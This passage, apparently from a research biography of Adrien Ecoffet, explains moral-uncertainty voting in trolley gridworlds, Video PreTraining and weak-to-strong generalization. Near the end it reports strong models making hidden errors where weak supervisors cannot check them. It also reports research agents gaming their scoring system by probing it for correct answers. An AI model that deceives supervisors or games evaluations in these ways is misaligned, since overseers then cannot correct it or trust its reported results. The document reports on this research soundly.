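Ecoffet and Lehman tested both voting methods in gridworlds, which are simple games played on a small grid. A trolley moves one square to the right at every step, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. To divert the trolley, the agent must be standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes four games, starting with the classic trolley problem. The second adds a large man whom the agent can push onto the tracks, the third puts a guard in front of him, and the fourth lets the agent trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

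Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Every 500,000 steps, the researchers mapped the agent's decisions by running one episode for each combination of 300 credence settings and 300 values for the number of people at risk. The plots show how much credence in utilitarianism it takes to change the agent's choice for each number of people. No run took more than a day on a single processor, but the researchers made only one run per variant.

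In the slides for their conference talk, Lehman and Ecoffet say a good method should respond to the stakes, be able to compromise, and ignore options that no theory wants. In the tests, Nash voting met only the last criterion, and variance voting met only the first two.

### Stakes and compromise

In the classic problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, whether two people or ten were at risk. This was expected, because there is no reason to save votes when there is only one decision.

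The result changed when each episode contained two consecutive trolley problems. The budget now had to last for both, and the voting agents did not know how many people the second trolley would threaten. If the stakes were low in the first problem, they saved votes for the second. The agent's first choice therefore depended partly on the number of people at risk, although the boundary between switching and doing nothing was irregular because training had not converged. Agents in the real world make many decisions, so insensitivity to the stakes of a single decision may matter less there. Variance voting responded to the stakes even when there was only one decision.

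The second game offers a compromise. The agent can push the large man, divert the trolley to a track with two people on it, or let it hit the $X$ people on the main track. The two theories score these options as follows:

| | Push the man | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Deontology treats using the man's body to stop the trolley as worse than diverting it. With ten people on the main track, switching is almost as good as pushing the man according to utilitarianism, and much better according to deontology. Yet apart from a few stray points on the plot, the agent using Nash voting never switched, and instead took the action ranked highest by whichever theory had more credence, however small the lead.

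Variance voting did switch. A simplified calculation that treats the game as a single choice between three options shows how often. The typical spread of the scores (the square root of the mean variance) is about 2.29 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology. With credences $C_U$ and $C_D$, switching beats pushing and doing nothing, respectively, when

$$\frac{3\,C_D}{1.70}>\frac{C_U}{2.29}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(X-2)\,C_U}{2.29}>\frac{C_D}{1.70}$$

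With ten people on the main track, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is between about 14 and 80 percent. With four people, the range narrows to between 40 and 80 percent. The trained agents showed the same pattern and chose the compromise more often as the stakes rose.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting failed to compromise because each voting agent knew exactly which opponent it had to beat. They therefore trained the voting agents against unknown opponents, which could represent utilitarianism, deontology or an invented theory that scores pushing at −1 and switching at −4. When utilitarianism faced deontology in the test, the agent sometimes switched. This supports their explanation, though training was unstable here too.

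In the guard game, agents trained with ordinary Q-learning showed the illusion of control, often lying to the guard and then failing to push the man. With SARSA, this happened only in rare errors near the decision boundary. Nash voting also largely avoided it.

### An option that nobody wants

In the fourth game, utilitarianism gives doomsday a score of −300 and deontology gives it −10. Both theories rank it last, and the agent never chose it. But its presence made an agent with variance voting do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched.

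The simplified calculation shows why. Without doomsday, the typical spread of the scores is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With doomsday, it is 139.9 and 4.5. Since variance voting divides each theory's scores by this spread, both votes on the original two options shrink, but the utilitarian vote shrinks about six times as much. The agent now switches only if

$$C_U>\frac{31.1}{X+30.1}$$

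| People on the main track | Utilitarian credence needed without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 4 | 63% | 91% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

An agent with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism would save the ten people in the first case and let them die in the second. This is a serious defect because most real agents have some terrible action available. For example, a self-driving car can nearly always steer into a crowd. Whether its designers include that action in the calculation could change which of two reasonable actions the car chooses.

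The obvious remedy is to delete any option that every theory ranks below another. This works in this game, but it can fail if even one theory with a tiny credence favors doomsday. For example, if a third theory with a credence of 0.1 percent ranks doomsday first and is indifferent between the other two options, doomsday has to stay on the list and the threshold returns to about 78 percent. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the variance could instead cover only the actions the agent takes, but they did not test this. Nash voting gave the same results with and without doomsday.

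Random choice between theories can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, but repeated draws will eventually pick a disastrous theory. If designers draw only once, before deploying the agent, the risk builds up across agents instead of across steps, because many teams may deploy agents and each agent brings its own draw. Designers would also have to draw again whenever they revised their credences.

### How far the results go

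The games are tiny, and all are variations on one thought experiment. The programmers wrote the moral scores by hand, and the designer sets the credences. The researchers ran each variant only once, so it is unclear how much the plots would change if they repeated the training.

Nash voting was often unstable. When Ecoffet and Lehman combined two rounds with the three-option game, it never settled, and they could not tell whether a stable solution existed. For the unstable experiments, they chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium instead of the plot from the end of training. They published all 20 plots for each of these cases so readers can check the choice.

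The main findings do not depend much on those plots, because simple calculations also show that variance voting responds to the stakes, compromises, and changes its choice when doomsday is added. The evidence that Nash voting learns to save votes, or that it compromises with unknown opponents, is weaker because both results come from unstable runs. The researchers also warn, though they did not test this, that a voting agent might learn to create emergencies for a rival theory so that the rival uses up its budget.

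They proposed moving to more realistic settings, perhaps existing video games with added moral scores that reflect the characters' welfare and rights. An agent in the real world would need much more, including software that recognizes bodily harm, distress in people and animals, and violations of laws or social norms.

### The case for ethical machines

Ecoffet and Lehman argue that people could safely use RL agents in more places if the agents could follow human moral norms. Standard RL tasks have a single measure of success, but a robot in a home can succeed at its task in many unacceptable ways. A robotic vacuum cleaner might clean the floor and hurt the cat. For this argument, machines need only avoid conduct that most people reject, not solve moral philosophy. For the vacuum cleaner, a rule against hurting cats may be enough. Moral uncertainty matters more where respectable theories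 disagree, as they might about how a self-driving car should distribute risk.

For their second argument, they quote Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest," because a program runs only if someone has made its ideas precise. Their own work is a good example. Philosophers had proposed dividing a theory's scores by their spread, but had not settled which scores to include when an agent makes a series of decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman had to choose, and the doomsday game then revealed a drawback of dividing by the spread.

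The boldest claim is that RL may one day produce "superhumanly ethical" agents from which people can learn, much as Go players have learned from RL programs. The comparison is weak in one important respect, because ethics has nothing like the rules that determine who has won a game of Go. Those rules let a program discover that an unfamiliar move is good. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) cites philosophical arguments that moral disagreement among reasonable people rules out a definitive ground truth. It recommends judging language models by the quality and consistency of their moral reasoning instead.

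People could still learn from a machine that found inconsistencies in their views or predicted consequences they had missed. But the gridworld agents cannot show that one theory is better than another, because the designer sets their credences. Ecoffet and Lehman hoped that later agents would revise their own credences, and left open what evidence should guide those revisions.

A machine can change people's moral views without teaching them anything. The change could be for the worse, even if it lasts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) distinguishes a lasting change of view from compliance, where people change their answers under social pressure but privately think as before.

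### Would a common scale be better?

Voting is necessary only if moral theories have no common scale. People do seem able to weigh different moral considerations against each other, and Ecoffet and Lehman mention deriving a scale from people's judgments as an alternative.

Suppose people who give utilitarianism and deontology equal credence are only just willing to switch the trolley when five people are at risk. Switching then prevents a net harm to four people, so one unit on the deontological scale equals harm to four people. With ten people on the track, the agent should switch if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 4/13, or 31 percent. Adding the doomsday option does not affect this threshold, because each option keeps its own score. The result also no longer depends on the situations used in training.

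But people may disagree about the scale. If another group would switch only when 20 people are at risk, the exchange rate is 19 and the threshold for ten people rises to 68 percent. The designer then has to decide whose judgments to use. An agent tuned this way would also start from people's existing judgments, which limits how much it could teach them.

A common scale brings another problem, known as fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two burning rooms. In the right-hand room it can see a person who has collapsed. The left-hand room may contain four people, with a probability of 50 percent. The robot's utilitarian theory favors the left-hand room, where it can expect to save two people, and its deontological theory favors the person in visible danger:

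| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has almost no credence in deontology, the theory that favors going right. With these scores, any credence in deontology above about 0.011 percent would lead to the same choice. Szabo and colleagues prove that, by their definition, maximizing expected choice-worthiness is as vulnerable to fanaticism as a method can be.

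Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, and argue that differences in the size of their scores cannot just be "normalised away," because some theories hold that more is at stake. They compare the deontological scores to the ban on torture in international law, which allows no exceptions even to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, variance voting, which rescales the scores, avoids fanaticism partly by discarding moral information, though it loses nothing if the large deontological scores are only a matter of units. This is the old dispute about whether moral theories can be compared, and the gridworld results cannot settle it.

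Szabo and colleagues propose ranking actions by the weighted median of their scores, which they prove is not fanatical. With only two theories, however, the weighted median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the ranking ignores the stakes, as Nash voting did in the classic problem.

### Objections to fixed credences and to RL

Szabo and Modgil argue that an agent's credences in moral theories should change with the situation. Surveys usually measure people's moral preferences with simplified cases that leave out much of what matters in practice. Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism where an agent cannot predict consequences well. An agent may also have to rely less on rules in an unexpected situation. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park should not keep out an ambulance.

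The existing framework addresses part of this objection. Q-values are expectations, so they already reflect uncertainty that the agent has learned to predict. The objection still holds for errors in the predictions themselves, which Q-values do not correct. Szabo and Modgil also warn that learning by trial and error can be disastrous when the errors harm people. A simulator would reduce this danger, provided it represented the morally important features of the world.

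Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticize the wider trend of treating morality as one more reward to maximize while neglecting philosophy. This criticism hardly fits Ecoffet and Lehman, who took their central ideas from philosophers. Their work has a harder time answering another objection, that an RL agent can justify a decision only by saying it maximized its reward. Knoks and Slavkovik note that people may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would expect more from a machine.

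They also stress that people can do the right thing for the wrong reason. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying has responded well to the situation, unlike someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes. A voting system can at least record how strongly each theory supported an action, but it cannot show whether the networks behind the votes responded to the morally relevant facts or to some accidental feature of the grid.

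### Moral uncertainty in language models

Language models can state their reasons, but those reasons are not always stable. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models more than 600 trolley problems. The models tended to appeal to duties while working toward an answer, but shifted toward consequences when explaining it afterwards. Such explanations may therefore be a poor guide to how a model reached its decision.

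Other researchers use language models to supply the moral scores that Ecoffet and Lehman wrote by hand. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first train an RL agent on an ordinary task. A language model then rates how strongly each of five ethical perspectives, including utilitarian and deontological ones, supports each of the agent's possible actions. A formula combines these ratings into an extra reward for further training.

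One of their test games, Finding Milk, has crying babies who need attention and sleeping babies whom the agent should not disturb. The journal version, *AMULED*, reports that the extra training led the agent to attend to 63.1 percent more crying babies and disturb 60.3 percent fewer sleeping ones, with a path only 5.1 percent longer. The researchers repeated their runs 50 times. But the method abandons proportional say, because its formula reduces the weight of a perspective that conflicts with the others. A theory can therefore lose influence merely because it is in the minority.

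Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, use "moral uncertainty" to mean a model's uncertainty about which of two options to choose, rather than its credence in ethical theories. They gave 32 open models dilemmas about self-driving cars and compared the answers with the preferences of people in a large survey. They made the models less certain by randomly switching off parts of their attention mechanism, which determines how a model combines information from different parts of a text. At the higher of two settings, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human preferences. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance fell from 0.703 to 0.550, where 0 is a perfect match.

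This does not show that the models became more ethical, because the survey also measured whether people would rather spare those of higher social status, and a model can score better by copying that preference. Kwon and colleagues ask whether machines should imitate human judgments or try to improve on them, and warn that added randomness makes decisions less predictable when the stakes are high.

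Anthropic and OpenAI handle ethical disagreement through written priorities and judgment instead of numerical votes. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, before ethics when the two conflict. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts from faithfulness to human intent. Within firm limits and under human oversight, a model should serve what people value and use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. Both documents give human oversight a role that the voting methods lack. An agent using variance voting carries out whatever wins the vote, and the method has no rule for stopping when a person objects.

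## Work at OpenAI: learning from video, weak-to-strong generalization and public statements, 2021 to 2026

At OpenAI, Ecoffet returned to hard exploration problems like those Go-Explore had tackled, this time using recordings of people. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and seven colleagues, including Ecoffet, trained an agent to play Minecraft from online videos. Such videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so an agent cannot simply copy the player's actions.

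The researchers first paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result of the action. They then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept about 70,000 clean hours, and used the model to label the actions. Finally, they trained an agent to imitate those actions from past frames alone.

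Finally, after further training on videos of the early game, the agent trained by RL, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to make one. The agent made one within 10 minutes in 2.5 percent of episodes, compared with 12 percent for human players given the same goal. An agent that started RL without training on the videos received almost no reward.

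In VPT, one model labeled data for another, and the labels were mostly right. Ecoffet's next major project was about what happens when the labels are often wrong.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than the humans who supervise them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, quoted in the commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could disempower or even wipe out humanity and might arrive within the decade.

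The team planned to align an AI system well enough that it could safely do alignment research. After testing it, they would use a large amount of computing power to have it work out how to align even smarter systems. The commentator was deeply skeptical and did not see how this made the hard parts of the problem any easier. The first system might already be better than people at important parts of alignment research, so the plan depends on humans supervising something they only partly understand.

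OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. Its best-known paper had appeared five months earlier.

### A small model in place of the human supervisor

Companies train chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works when people can tell good answers from bad. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may not be able to tell whether the code is safe to run.

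Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a small language model in place of the human to supervise a stronger one. Ecoffet was one of ten primary authors out of twelve, and the team presented the work at ICML in 2024. They hoped that the strong model would already have the relevant knowledge and that its supervisor would only need to get it to use that knowledge. The risk is that the strong model also copies its supervisor's mistakes.

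Each experiment has three steps:

1. Finetune a small model (train it further on a particular task) with correct answers, then let it label new examples. These weak labels contain mistakes.
2. Finetune a large model on the weak labels. This model is the student.
3. Finetune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

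When the student does better than its supervisor, the researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 percent of test questions right, the student 78 percent, and the model trained on correct answers 90 percent. The PGR is (78 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the model trained on correct answers has a PGR of 1. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. In this example, it gets 22 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 10 percent for the model trained on correct answers.

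### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The language tasks were 22 existing datasets turned into yes-or-no questions. Four came from an ethics benchmark and covered justice, virtue, deontology and utilitarianism. In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, they had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using OpenAI's ChatGPT data.

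| Task | PGR with plain finetuning | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About 50% with a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 as student | Confidence loss: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Intermediate models: higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the chatbot conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

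Student models beat their supervisors in almost every setting. But the poor result on reward modeling matters most for alignment, because RLHF reinforces behavior based on a reward model's scores. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work badly on superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

In the chess experiments, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap for a given supervisor, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. The remedy was bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which trains a larger one, and so on up to the final student. With two models in between, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of leveling off. Bootstrapping helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

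### How the confidence loss works

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from letting the student trust its own judgment. In ordinary finetuning, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, measures only how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. The confidence loss adds a second part:

$$L_{\text{conf}}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x),f_w(x)\bigr)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\bigr)$$

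Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" on question $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer, set to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

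This is equivalent to training the student on a mixture of the two answers. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 30 percent, the student assigns it 80 percent, and the threshold is 50 percent. Ordinary finetuning pulls the student down toward 30 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the student's 80 percent is above the threshold and counts as 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5 percent, and the student keeps its answer.

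The method helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In plain finetuning, a student with a much weaker supervisor often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. The method reduced this decline.

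For smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It is also hard to use on tasks that don't have a few fixed answers, because the researchers set the threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes." More fundamentally, the added part reinforces the student's existing answers, so if a strong model were confidently wrong about what people want, the confidence loss would strengthen the error.

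### When a student can surpass its supervisor

The usefulness of weak labels depends on the pattern of their errors as well as their accuracy. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same number of mistakes but different patterns of error. When the mistakes were random, the student could not predict them, so it learned the underlying task and became far more accurate than its labels. It hardly improved on its supervisor when the mistakes followed a pattern it could easily copy. People's mistakes often follow patterns. For example, raters who prefer confident-sounding answers will keep making the same kind of error.

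*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the students' success. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. For example, a small model might recognize a bad film review only by words such as "boring," while a large model can also recognize sarcasm. The small model correctly labels sarcastic reviews that contain the word "boring." From these, the large model can learn that sarcasm often signals a bad review, then correctly classify sarcastic reviews that the small model gets wrong.

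The gain therefore depends on how many examples contain both kinds of pattern, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap density. With very few such examples, the student may get worse at easy cases. The researchers recommend looking for data with more overlap instead of only inventing new training methods. For superalignment, people would have to find situations that they can judge correctly and that also contain the patterns that only the AI understands. Such situations may not exist for every important question.

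### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues describe two main ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. A model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a more accurate one. Today's large models have no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

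The researchers tested how much this matters by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every question, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since no real model will find human opinions written into every question, but it shows that the main results depend heavily on the student finding its supervisor hard to copy. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) supports this with a proof that a student's performance tends toward its supervisor's unless something constrains the training.

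The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text included people's answers to similar questions, so the finetuning may have drawn out answers it had effectively seen. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text, which could make it harder to draw out.

An experiment with images partly addresses this. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, supervised a stronger model that had learned from unlabeled images. The student reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So weak supervision can bring out knowledge that a model learned without being shown answers, at least for recognizing objects. Burns and colleagues also suggested testing the analogy on real people, for instance by having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

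The team's wider plan also assumes that researchers can align an AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values. Ecoffet had addressed some of those questions directly in his work on moral uncertainty. The plan further assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own and therefore will not deceive their supervisors.

### Can strong models deceive weak supervisors?

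A strong model trained by a weaker one might behave well where the weaker model can check its behavior and badly where the weaker model cannot. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, using models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A weak model taught a strong one to prefer harmless answers, while the strong model was also given a second, conflicting goal. In one version this goal was to be helpful, and in another, training rewarded the strong model for leaning further toward harmful answers whenever it had already preferred one.

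The conflict made the students get some cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these new errors that were in cases the strong model understood but the weak one did not. They counted a model as understanding a case if its confidence exceeded 75 percent. This share is the "deception score", so if the conflict caused 100 new errors and 30 were in such cases, the score would be 30 percent.

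They found such errors in almost all their experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models grew. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model only partly reduced the problem. Such errors are a serious concern for superalignment, where the gap could be very large and the supervisor would not notice them.

The evidence doesn't fully support the word "deception", however, because the score measures where errors occur, not whether the student meant to hide them. The score would also tend to rise with a more capable student even if the new errors were spread evenly, because more of them would fall in cases that only the student understands. The finding still matters because a supervisor can't correct an error without seeing it, whatever its cause.

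### Later methods and automated researchers

Later work improved on the original methods but did not close the gap in general. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the student only on labels that seem likely to help. On three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, this worked better than always using the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argued that substantial room for improvement remains whether the strong model trains on the weak labels directly or improves them first.

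A large gap between supervisor and student remained a problem. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved much more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. Superalignment, however, concerns students that are far more capable than their supervisors.

The highest PGR came from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their task was to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using labels from a model with 0.5 billion. Two of the paper's five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked with Ecoffet on the 2023 paper.

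Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with patterns inside the strong model, then favored answers that stayed the same when the two options were swapped. Another selected examples by overlap density and reached 0.75.

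The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their success may come from tuning to one test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second method the researchers tried on new tasks reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

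Wen and colleagues then tried one of the most successful ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own preferences well enough, and they tested only this one idea. The agents nearly solved the problem for one pair of small models, but their method has not yet worked at the scale where superalignment would matter.

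The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. The team's 2023 plan was to hand alignment research to AI, but in this work people still had to check that the AI had done the research it was given.

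### Public statements

Little is on record about Ecoffet's personal views on AI safety apart from co-authored papers. In June 2026, Ecoffet's profile on X (@AdrienLE) read "Trying to make AGI go well." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.
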